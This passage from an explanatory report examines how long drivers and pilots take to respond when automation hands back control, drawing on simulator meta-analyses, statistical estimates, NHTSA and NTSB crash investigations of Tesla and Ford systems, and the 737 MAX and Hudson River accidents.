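| Clark and Feng, 2017 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | −0.05 |
| Dogan and colleagues, 2021 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Huang and Pitts, 2022 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 0.01 |
| Shahini and colleagues, 2023 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 0.11 |
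| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 0.08 |

In the BMW experiment by Gold and colleagues, takeover time rises by 0.4 seconds for each extra second of time budget, by far the steepest increase of the six experiments. The average increase across the six is about 0.1 seconds. Even at the BMW rate, drivers gain 0.6 seconds for the manoeuvre from each extra second, so longer budgets help.

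This makes it hard to apply a takeover time measured in one situation to another. A time measured with a 15-second budget overstates how long people need, because some of them were not hurrying. With a 4-second budget, the result is closer to how quickly people can take over, but some drivers may have steered before they had looked properly. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat a short average takeover time as a goal in itself, and to use longer-range sensors to give drivers more time.

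### Slow conditions also vary more

Of the 520 conditions, 397 had a reported standard deviation as well as a mean, and the two rose together (correlation 0.82). In an experiment where people only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, the mean was 0.87 seconds and the standard deviation was 0.24 seconds. In the 60-second countdown experiment, they were 19.8 and 9.3 seconds.

We would expect this if a harder situation multiplies every driver's takeover time by roughly the same factor. If using a handheld tablet makes everyone 26% slower, a driver who would have taken 2 seconds takes about 0.5 seconds longer, and one who would have taken 6 seconds takes about 1.6 seconds longer. Measures that shorten the average should therefore usually help slow drivers most.

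Slower average takeover times do not always come with a wider spread. In the traffic experiment by Körber and colleagues, young adults in moderate traffic averaged 3.32 seconds (standard deviation 1.44) without a phone-like conversation and 3.70 seconds (standard deviation 0.97) with one. Each group had about 18 people, so one or two slow drivers could account for the difference in spread.

### How many drivers would miss the deadline

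The mean and standard deviation give a rough idea of how many drivers would fail to act within a given time budget, if we assume a shape for the distribution. Takeover times bunch together at the low end and trail off towards long times. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. For a mean m and standard deviation s, the bell curve has

variance σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and mean μ = ln(m) − σ²/2.

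For the young adults in moderate traffic without the conversation, the mean takeover time m is 3.32 seconds and the standard deviation s is 1.44 seconds, which gives σ = 0.415 and μ = 1.114. The logarithm of a 7-second budget is then (ln 7 − 1.114)/0.415 = 2.0 standard deviations above the mean of the logarithms, so 2.3% of drivers would take longer than 7 seconds.

The table repeats the calculation for other time budgets and for two more groups from Liang's review. It shows the share of drivers who would not yet have started to steer or brake when the time ran out.

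| Drivers | Mean (standard deviation) | 3 s | 5 s | 7 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults, no traffic | 2.58 (0.97) | 28% | 2.3% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| Young adults, moderate traffic | 3.32 (1.44) | 51% | 12% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Older adults who had been reading, low urgency | 4.33 (1.84) | 76% | 29% | 8.3% | 1.2% |

The means in the first and last rows differ by less than 2 seconds, but the share of drivers who have not taken over by 7 seconds differs by a factor of nearly 50.

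Some drivers who respond within the time budget would still be too late to stop. In the lorry example, stopping requires hard braking by 4.9 seconds. About 13% of the young adults in moderate traffic would miss that point, although only 2.3% would still not have responded by 7 seconds.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. In moderate traffic, the lognormal implies that one driver in 480 would take longer than 10 seconds, while a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation implies about one in 570,000. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal fitted their data better than a bell curve, but their data were group averages, which provide little information about the slowest individuals.

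Even the lognormal may underestimate how often very slow responses occur. In the unhurried simulator study by Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, one driver took 25.75 seconds to respond. A lognormal that matches the median and the middle half of the responses in that study would produce a response that slow less than once in a billion takeovers.

The calculation also treats takeover times as fixed, although they partly depend on the time budget. The young adults had 7 seconds. Many would have hurried if they had only 3, so 51% is probably too high. The older readers were in no hurry, so their figures for short time budgets are even less reliable.

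Published averages usually leave out people who never responded, which can also distort the apparent effect of the time budget. Suppose an experiment with a 5-second budget discarded everyone who took longer than that. In moderate traffic, the reported mean would fall from 3.32 to 2.94 seconds even though nobody acted faster. With a 7-second budget and the same rule, it would be 3.21 seconds. The mean would therefore rise by 0.13 seconds per extra second of budget, about as much as it typically did in the six experiments above. Real experiments seldom lose that many drivers, and these exclusions cannot explain why people also slow down when they have 15 seconds or more. But they could account for part of why people seem to respond faster when the budget is short.

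### Later reviews

Three later reviews pooled different sets of studies. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, by Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), covered 36 journal papers. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and used them to develop the idea of a takeover buffer. Sekadakis and Yannis analysed 51 studies of Level 2 and 3 automation in a paper announced by NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens.

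| Review | Studies included | Typical takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 129, up to 2018, including theses and posters | mean of 2.72 s |
| Soares and colleagues | 36 journal papers, 2015 to 2020, simulators only | three quarters of averages between 1.5 and 3.5 s |
| Liang and colleagues | 100 articles in English, 2010 to 2025 | mean of 2.65 s where studies recommended a budget |
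| NRSO | 51 studies of Levels 2 and 3 | about 6.3 s, implied by the reported effects |

The first three reviews agree well, although Soares and colleagues excluded the unpublished work that Zhang and colleagues had sought out, and Liang and colleagues did not count a button press as a takeover. These differences therefore seem to matter little. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviews include many of the same experiments.

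Who is driving matters more. Liang and colleagues also calculated that 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the simulator average.

Soares and colleagues sorted 150 average takeover times into four groups of similar experiments. Two groups each averaged about 2.6 seconds, but one had a significantly higher crash rate, and its drivers more often had to do another task. The crash comparison is tentative because only 22 of the 150 averages came with a crash rate.

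All four reviews find that takeover times rise with the time budget. Liang and colleagues also propose that takeovers get worse again when the budget is too long, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. Few of the experiments listed in their review tested this. In the one with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, the researchers recommended 15 seconds.

The Athens analysis conflicts with the others on urgency and traffic. It found that urgent requests lengthened takeover times by 36.7% and that each step up in traffic volume shortened them by 10.8%. All three of Zhang's methods gave the opposite result for both. Sekadakis's doctoral dissertation, *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, gives the equation in seconds. Urgency adds 2.318 seconds, which is 36.7% of about 6.3 seconds, so the percentages must refer to a takeover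 of that length. The other effects imply nearly the same figure.

The equation overestimates the time measured in the BMW experiment. For 28-year-olds with an alert, a 7-second budget, a three-lane motorway and an urgent hazard, it predicts 5.4 or 6.0 seconds, depending on whether free-flowing traffic counts as 1 or 0, but the measured average was 2.89 seconds.

Differences in how the studies defined takeover time could explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues rejected 18 records for defining it differently or unclearly, whereas Sekadakis reports inconsistent definitions among the studies in the Athens analysis. In the equation, alerts also shorten takeovers by 4.1 seconds, compared with 0.58 seconds in Zhang's within-study comparison. A gap that large would make sense if some studies without an alert started timing long before drivers had any reason to act.

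For urgency and traffic, the within-study results are more believable because they come from experiments that changed one thing at a time. The Athens analysis found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering and moderately more crashes, which makes more sense if urgent situations make people act fast. Its estimate of 0.11 seconds of takeover time per extra second of time budget matches the experiments listed by Liang and colleagues.

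### Predicting one driver's takeover time

The adaptive budgets proposed in Delft depend on predicting how long a driver will need. Ayoub and colleagues trained XGBoost, a model that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, on Zhang's data. It used seven features, including urgency, time budget, age and whether drivers were holding a device.

The model's typical error (the root mean square) was 0.81 seconds, compared with 0.89 for a simple linear model and about 1.24 for guessing the overall average every time. The model was most accurate on fast conditions, with an error of 0.27 seconds for those averaging under 2 seconds. Only 11 of the 519 conditions averaged more than 6 seconds, so there were few slow examples to train it on, and the researchers had removed the 19.79-second condition as an outlier.

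Even these figures may overstate the model's accuracy. The researchers tested it on conditions left out of the fitting, but apparently did not leave out whole studies. Since so much of the variation lies between studies, the model may have done well partly because it was fitted to other conditions from the same experiments.

More importantly, the model predicts a group's average takeover time. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that crashes depend on individual takeover times and suggest adding data about the particular driver. An earlier model by Gold, Happee and Bengler used 753 individual takeovers from six simulator experiments. Its typical error was also 0.81 seconds, and it explained 43% of the variation. The time budget, traffic and previous takeovers were the useful predictors, while age and the driver's other task added little.

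Newer models use cameras and body sensors to follow the driver's state. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) compares their reported accuracy:

- DeepTake sorted takeover times into three categories and was right 92.8% of the time.
- A neural network that follows changes over time was off by an average of 0.91 seconds. It predicted the movement of the eyes to within 0.25 seconds, the foot to within 0.47 and the hands to within 0.81.
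- A model based on brain recordings was off by 0.51 to 0.54 seconds when tested on people whose data it had not used.
- An XGBoost model reported an average error of only 0.15 seconds.

The review ranks the models by these numbers, which is risky because the numbers come from different experiments. An error of half a second is impressive if takeover times range from 1 to 10 seconds, but much less so if nearly all are between 2 and 3. The brain-recording model's test was the most relevant to a car with a new owner, but few drivers would wear electrodes. The review also finds that the models account poorly for individual differences and that most were trained on simulator data, so they may do worse on real roads.

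A designer can allow for prediction errors by adding time. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.81 seconds, an extra 1.9 seconds would cover 99% of drivers. Real errors are probably larger for slow drivers, who need the allowance most. No amount of extra time covers a driver who doesn't respond, and a model trained only on completed takeovers will predict a takeover time even for a driver who is asleep.

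## What crashes and road data show about drivers in automated cars

Crash investigations provide the best records of what ordinary drivers do when the automation misses something. The cars have often logged speed, pedal use and steering, and a few have logged where the driver was looking. Most had Level 2 systems and issued no takeover request, so investigators work out how long the hazard was in view and what the driver did in that time.

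### Crashes at the scenes of other crashes

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control with automatic steering. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating it because Teslas kept hitting emergency vehicles that had stopped at earlier crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 collisions with stopped emergency vehicles and road maintenance trucks, all on motorways.

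On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. A surprised driver needs about 1.5 seconds just to reach the brake, so the handoff came far too late to be useful. Forward collision warnings came on in most of the crashes, but only just before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half.

A driver who was watching the road had much longer to react, since in the crashes with video the scene was visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. NHTSA had more detailed data for 11 of the crashes, and none of those drivers took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. All 11 cars had detected hands on the wheel, which was how Autopilot checked that drivers were paying attention. Only two drivers got a reminder in the last five minutes before the crash, so most were apparently meeting the system's requirements.

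Because of the late switch-off, a count of only the cars with Autopilot on at the moment of impact would miss some of these crashes. NHTSA's reporting rules avoid this by covering serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

### Seconds available and seconds used

NHTSA later widened the investigation, known as EA22002, and closed it in April 2024. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. That left 467:

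- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.
- In 145, the Tesla lost grip on a slippery road.
- In 111, the driver apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident.

All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were frontal. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives more detail on 143 frontal crashes between 2018 and August 2022. For 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long before impact an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard. The last column converts these times into distances for a car at a steady 70 mph.

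| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | 313 m or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | 156–313 m |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | 63–156 m |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | under 63 m |

Stopping from 70 mph on a dry road takes 61 metres of hard braking, so the driver has to start braking about 2 seconds before the car would otherwise hit the hazard. The driver also needs 1.5 seconds to reach the brake, for a total of about 3.5 seconds. The hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes, so an attentive driver at that speed should have been able to stop in more than half of them.

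Most drivers responded late or not at all. In 135 incidents where the logs recorded the driver's actions, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% did not steer or steered that late. Only 18% braked earlier and only 22% steered earlier, so at least 60% did neither before the last second. Hard braking slows a car by about 18 mph each second, so a driver who began braking one second before impact at 70 mph would still hit the obstacle at over 50 mph.

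The visible times probably overstate how long drivers had to act, because drivers can see a stopped car, like the stationary lorry, long before it looks like a threat. Flashing lights and cones warn drivers earlier, but even an attentive driver approaching an ordinary stationary car may have much less than 10 seconds after recognising the danger. NHTSA does not match drivers' responses to the visible times, so we cannot tell from its figures whether drivers with 10 seconds responded better than those with 3.

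### Handoffs that drivers caused by accident

Turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autopilot's steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed but no longer followed the lane. NHTSA examined 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have done this without realising, and 43 of them happened less than 5 seconds later.

These were real handoffs, and they show a weakness in takeover time as a measure. The drivers ended the automatic steering by moving the wheel themselves, and after that nobody was steering properly. Yet if takeover time ends at the first steering movement above some threshold, these drivers would be recorded as taking over instantly.

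Autopilot's design contributed. Other Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves, but Autopilot resisted the driver and then switched off. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with few limits on how they could use the system. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to improve the warnings and make clearer which functions were on. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked.

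The crashes on slippery roads are harder to blame on inattention. The cars generally left their lane almost immediately after losing grip, so even an attentive driver may have been unable to recover. The driver's best chance to prevent the crash was earlier, when deciding whether to use Autopilot in wet conditions.

Drivers' accounts of who was in control can also be wrong. In June 2026 a Tesla in Katy, Texas, crashed into a house at high speed and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Federal investigators found that he or she had overridden it by pressing the accelerator hard (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). Without the car's data, the crash might have entered the statistics as an automation failure.

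### What a crash file leaves out

Crash investigations don't include drivers who look up, see a fire engine and brake in time. The 82% who braked late or not at all is therefore a share of only the drivers who had an incident. Among all drivers who met a hazard, the share could be far lower.

Suppose that Level 2 cars meet 10,000 hazards that the automation misses. The driver is watching the road in 9,500 cases and crashes in 19 of them. The driver is looking away in the other 500 and crashes in 100. Investigators would find that 84% of the drivers who crashed had been looking away, even though 95% of all the drivers were watching and nearly 99% avoided a crash. These numbers are invented. The real ones are unknown because nobody counts successful interventions.

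Even the count of crashes is incomplete. NHTSA says Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported US crashes. Other manufacturers know less. According to the NTSB, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, while Ford filed 35. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum. The difference in totals may be due more to which cars transmit crash data than to which are more dangerous.

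A few well-documented crashes can still disprove a general rule, such as a designer's assumption that any driver with 8 seconds will respond. An experiment that starts with an alarm is unlikely to reveal that some drivers don't respond, because the alarm makes people look up.

### San Antonio, glance by glance

The San Antonio crash is unusually well documented because the Ford had a camera that tracked the driver's eyes. The Honda was in view for about 12 seconds, and the driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact for looking away. The NTSB lists where he looked in the last 5 seconds, and the distances here are calculated from the car's speed of 74.7 mph.

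| Time before impact | Where the driver looked | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Navigation screen | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Navigation screen | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Navigation screen | 40 m |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 7 m |

He looked at the road for 1 second in total. (The NTSB report also gives a figure of 0.4 seconds, but its own list of glances adds up to 1.)

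To stop in time, he had to be braking hard by about 2.1 seconds before impact. If he had recognised the danger at the start of his glance at 120 metres, he would have had 1.5 seconds to reach the brake, the time Green estimates a surprised driver needs. But the Honda's image was less than a degree wide at that distance and grew by only about a tenth of a degree during the glance. When he looked up again at 53 metres, it was too late to stop.

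He had a better chance to react earlier, when the Honda first came into his line of sight nearly 10 seconds before he needed to brake. The road was lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, although neither he nor the driver who swerved round it remembered seeing them. He told police afterwards, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

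The NTSB blames the crash on distraction by the navigation screen and overreliance on the automation. The evidence for distraction is strong. Overreliance is harder to prove from one crash, because people also look at navigation screens when driving by hand. The driver knew the system well and kept looking away after two alerts, which supports the NTSB's view, but nobody can know how he would have behaved without the automation.

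### Looking ahead without seeing the road

Eight days later, another Ford using the same hands-free system, BlueCruise, hit a stationary Hyundai in Philadelphia at 72 mph and pushed it into a Toyota. The Hyundai's driver had stopped to help the Toyota's driver, whose car had broken down. Both of them died. The crash happened at 3:16 a.m. in roadworks with a 45 mph speed limit. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08, and tests also found cannabis.

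Despite the road's curve and crest, the driver could see at least 524 feet (160 metres) ahead. That gave her about 5 seconds at her speed, compared with 7.9 at the 45 mph speed limit. The difference in time to react was larger, because a faster car also needs more room to stop. Assuming the same hard braking as before, she had to brake within about 3 seconds of the Hyundai coming into view, compared with 6.7 seconds at the speed limit.

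She may have had even less time, because another car swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash and could have hidden them from her. The Ford's main module stored only 2 seconds of data from before impact, so investigators could not tell when the other car moved out of the way. The NTSB concluded that this driver, too, had adequate opportunity to respond. That conclusion is less secure than the one for San Antonio, although she would have had much more time if she had been driving at the speed limit.

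The car's camera system recorded her eyes as on the road throughout the last 5 seconds and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph the camera took 2 seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

### What a camera can tell about attention

The camera was on the steering column and could not detect objects above the wheel that blocked the driver's view. NTSB investigators tested this by having a man sit in the same position in the same model of car and look at a phone held on top of the wheel. The system classified him as looking through the windscreen every time.

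The San Antonio crash exposed a separate flaw in BlueCruise. The system gave its first alert after a driver had looked away continuously for 5 seconds, but a look at the road as short as 0.2 seconds could restart the count. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2, spending 96% of the time not watching the road, without getting an alert. The San Antonio driver's behavior was less extreme, but his brief looks at the road were enough for the system to rate him as attentive throughout the last 5 seconds before the crash.

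Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme, has stricter requirements for its top ratings. The car must warn a driver who looks away for 3 seconds. It must also warn a driver whose shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road restarts that count. Based on the NTSB's estimate of 14 to 20 seconds, the San Antonio driver might have received a further warning under the 10-second rule. The surviving data do not show whether he looked at the road for 2 seconds at any point between his two alerts, which would have restarted the count.

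Better cameras would still only record where a driver is looking. They could show when a driver has no chance of seeing a hazard, but not whether a driver facing the road has understood the hazard and means to act. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, said of the Autopilot crashes that "people can look engaged and not be engaged" (Krisher, 2022, *An investigation into 16 Tesla 'Autopilot' car crashes just got more serious*). The Volvo test-track experiment supports him, since 21 of its 76 drivers hit an object they were looking at.

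The NTSB still considers BlueCruise's camera an improvement on checking only for hands on the wheel. It asked Ford to make the system distinguish between a driver looking at a phone and one looking at the road, and warn drivers about repeated short glances away. It also recommended that NHTSA require such monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems.

Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes, according to ArcaMax. The company said it would seriously consider the recommendations. Its response about defects does not address the main criticism, that the system worked as designed but the design was inadequate. The alcohol explanation fits Philadelphia, but police in San Antonio found no sign that the Ford driver was drunk. The Honda driver there was drunk, which may be why the Honda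 had stopped in the middle of a motorway. Ford has since updated BlueCruise, but NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with the newer version, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

A warning only helps if the driver responds in time. Automatic emergency braking does not depend on the driver, and a US rule will require it on nearly all new cars from September 2029. The NTSB calculated that braking from 146 feet (45 metres) in the San Antonio crash would have cut the impact speed from 74 mph to about 39 mph. It cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76% at the higher speed and under 1% at the lower. At 45 metres the car was about 1.3 seconds from impact, which is too little time for most surprised drivers even to reach the brake.

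### Drivers who did not crash

Naturalistic studies, which record ordinary people's journeys from start to finish, can avoid some of the bias in crash files. They have repeatedly found that drivers use phones and screens more with Level 2 automation on than when driving by hand, according to the NTSB, and that drivers look away from the road for longer at a time. In one recent study, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 70 mph.

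This supports the idea that automation makes people less attentive, but some of the difference could come from the road. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may prefer quiet, straight roads, where they would look away more anyway.

In 2021 Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT published a study of where Tesla owners looked just before and after switching off Autopilot. In 290 cases from ordinary motorway driving, drivers looked at the road less before switching off than afterwards, and they did not compensate with longer glances ahead. The drivers started these handoffs themselves, so they could wait until they were ready. The study therefore doesn't measure how quickly they could have responded to a lorry in their lane.

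A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared the crash rates of Nissans and BMWs that had Level 2 systems with those of similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as collision warnings and emergency braking. The Level 2 cars did not crash less often. Because the study compared crash rates directly, it did not need a count of successful interventions, which is not available. But the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and their owners presumably drove by hand much of the time, which would hide a small benefit or harm.

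The fastest real-world responses come from professional test drivers. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, which occur when the automation hands back control or the test driver takes it. Early reports also included the driver's reaction time. Vinayak Dixit and colleagues analysed them in 2016 and found an average of 0.83 seconds, close to the 0.84 seconds that Google reported for its drivers. That is less than a third of the average in the pooled simulator studies, and not much longer than Green's 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for drivers who fully expect to brake.

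Like Google's drivers, these people had the job of watching for failures, so their times show what is possible under good conditions. The companies measured and reported the times themselves, and a driver can take hold of the controls before working out what to do. Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times rose as the cars covered more miles, and they suggest that the drivers were coming to trust the automation. Other things, such as the routes, may have changed during testing, but if Dixit and colleagues are right, even professionals react more slowly as they worry less about failures.

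### Investigations under way in 2026

In 2026 NHTSA stepped up an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system more capable than Autopilot, in 3.2 million cars. Condon reports that the investigation began after crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. In these conditions the driver may not see a hazard in time either. If fog limits the view to 60 metres, a car at 70 mph covers that distance in 1.9 seconds, and even an attentive driver cannot stop within it unless they have already slowed down.

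Other crashes are still hard to assess because outsiders lack the data. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a crash in New Jersey in which a Tesla crossed the median and killed a man. Tesla confirmed that its driver assistance was engaged, but that alone does not show how much warning the driver had or what the driver did, and the published data are redacted.

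NHTSA opened another investigation of Full Self-Driving in 2025. In some of the reported incidents, the car changed into an oncoming lane with little notice to the driver. Unlike a stopped vehicle that has been in view for 10 seconds, this danger begins with the car's own manoeuvre, so even a driver who is watching the road closely could have only a moment to realise that the car is making a mistake. NHTSA is examining whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond.

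## Response times assumed for pilots and drivers, and how the assumptions fared

Investigators can work out after a crash how long a person took to respond, but people who write safety rules have to assume a response in advance, sometimes without giving a number of seconds. These assumptions can be wrong. Boeing assumed 737 MAX pilots would respond to a fault much faster than some of them did. After the 2009 landing on the Hudson River, investigators tested the effect of a realistic delay in responding. Newer rules for Level 3 cars give drivers more time and require the car to stop safely if nobody responds.

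### The 737 MAX and the four-second response

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which tilted the stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when it shouldn't. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

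Pilots had two ways to stop the movement. Switches on the control wheel moved the stabiliser back electrically, but MCAS could start again 5 seconds later. Two cutout switches on the control stand disconnected the electric motor, and the pilots then had to adjust the stabiliser by hand. The cutout switches were part of the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which is one that keeps moving without a command.

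According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and would follow the procedure they had memorised. On this basis, Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic".

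Boeing assumed that pilots would deal with MCAS within four seconds, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The report traces the figure to guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which presumes that pilots will recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within that time. A review panel of aviation authorities found no studies to support the guidance and noted that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer.

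Boeing had evidence that 4 seconds was too short. In 2012, two of its pilots faced a runaway stabiliser in a simulator during a tightening turn. One, with help from a colleague, responded in about 4 seconds. The other took more than 10 seconds to reach for the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic", because by then nobody could stop the aircraft from going too fast. An engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether they should rate the hazard as catastrophic, assuming that some pilots would not recognise it quickly enough. Boeing cited the 10-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA.

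Two pilots are a tiny sample, and the turn made the fault more dangerous than it would have been in level flight. But the slow response came from a professional test pilot in a session about this type of fault. If one such pilot took more than 10 seconds, a designer can't safely assume that every airline pilot will need only four.

### What the crews were dealing with

Airline crews also had a harder problem than the test pilots. For the safety assessment, Boeing's engineers moved the simulator's stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. In a real aircraft, the sensor also triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The stick shaker started around take-off, so the crews were already trying to understand one problem when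 MCAS began moving the stabiliser.

The table shows how three crews responded. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the crash, with the same sensor fault.

| Flight | Use of the electric switches | Use of the cutout switches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | Countered several MCAS inputs | Used them, turned the motor back on, saw the problem return and used them again | Landed safely |
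| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 inputs in about 6 minutes, the last few only partly | Did not use them | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Partly countered the first input and fully countered the second | Used them while the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, then apparently turned the motor back on | Crashed after another input |

The first MCAS input on the Ethiopian flight lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began to counter it with the electric switches about 3 seconds after it ended. This was about 12 seconds after the stabiliser started moving, three times the assumed response time. He may have been pulling back on the column before then, which would also count as a response.

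The Lion Air crew countered a new MCAS input about every 18 seconds and kept the aircraft flying for minutes, so slow reactions cannot explain the crash. They apparently never identified the fault as a runaway stabiliser. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise it from continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabiliser, stopped when the pilots countered it, and started again. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had also chosen not to tell most MAX pilots that MCAS existed.

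The cutout switches were within reach on all three flights, but they were useful only once somebody worked out what was wrong. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight managed this after several inputs, and Indonesian investigators later reported that an off-duty pilot was in the cockpit with them.

An option can also become less useful while a crew is working this out. The Ethiopian pilots found the cutout switches, but these only stopped the trim from moving further. The nose was still trimmed down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The switches had also disconnected the electric motor that could have corrected the trim easily, which may be why the pilots turned the motor back on. Five seconds after they last corrected the trim electrically, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

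The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond immediately to a fault consider every alert that could accompany it. It also asked the FAA to develop validated ways to test such assumptions, and to require displays that make the most urgent action clear. It did not propose a longer standard response time. That seems right, since even 10 seconds would have been too short for a crew who took several minutes to identify the fault.

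### Thirty-five seconds above New York

In January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

Investigators had pilots repeat the flight in a simulator to find out whether the aircraft could have glided to an airport. The investigators discarded five of the 20 runs because of poor data or malfunctions. In the other 15, the pilots turned towards a runway as soon as the engines failed. The NTSB's 2010 accident report gives the results of these runs and of one more in which the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back.

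| Destination | When the pilot turned | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | Immediately | 5 of 7 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | Immediately | 2 of 6 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | Immediately | 1 of 2 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | After 35 seconds | 0 of 1 |

The simulator pilots knew what was about to happen and how they would respond. The 35-second delay represented the time a real crew would need to recognise how much thrust they had lost and decide where to go. It was an estimate, but the timing of the actual flight makes it plausible. Sullenberger took the controls about 12 seconds after the bird strike and called for a checklist 5 seconds later. About a minute after the strike, he told air traffic control that they might end up in the Hudson. By then the aircraft had descended from a peak of 3,060 feet to about 1,650 feet.

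One failed run is weak evidence that the delay mattered, because two of the seven immediate returns to the same runway also failed. A stronger reason to think it mattered is that an aircraft without engines can't regain the height it loses while the crew is deciding, and some of the immediate returns had no height to spare.

The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the best chance of a survivable accident. This conclusion holds even if a return was possible. Only about half of the simulated attempts to return succeeded even with no delay, and a direct return to LaGuardia meant crossing Manhattan. Sullenberger called the turn back "an irrevocable choice" because an aircraft that fell short could no longer have reached the river.

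When the findings came out, MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that tests showed the captain could have made it back safely. Airbus called a return technically feasible but still backed the pilots' decision. Airbus was describing what the aircraft could do, but the news report presented this as what the captain could have done. He could have reached the runway only if he had known immediately how badly the geese had damaged the engines.

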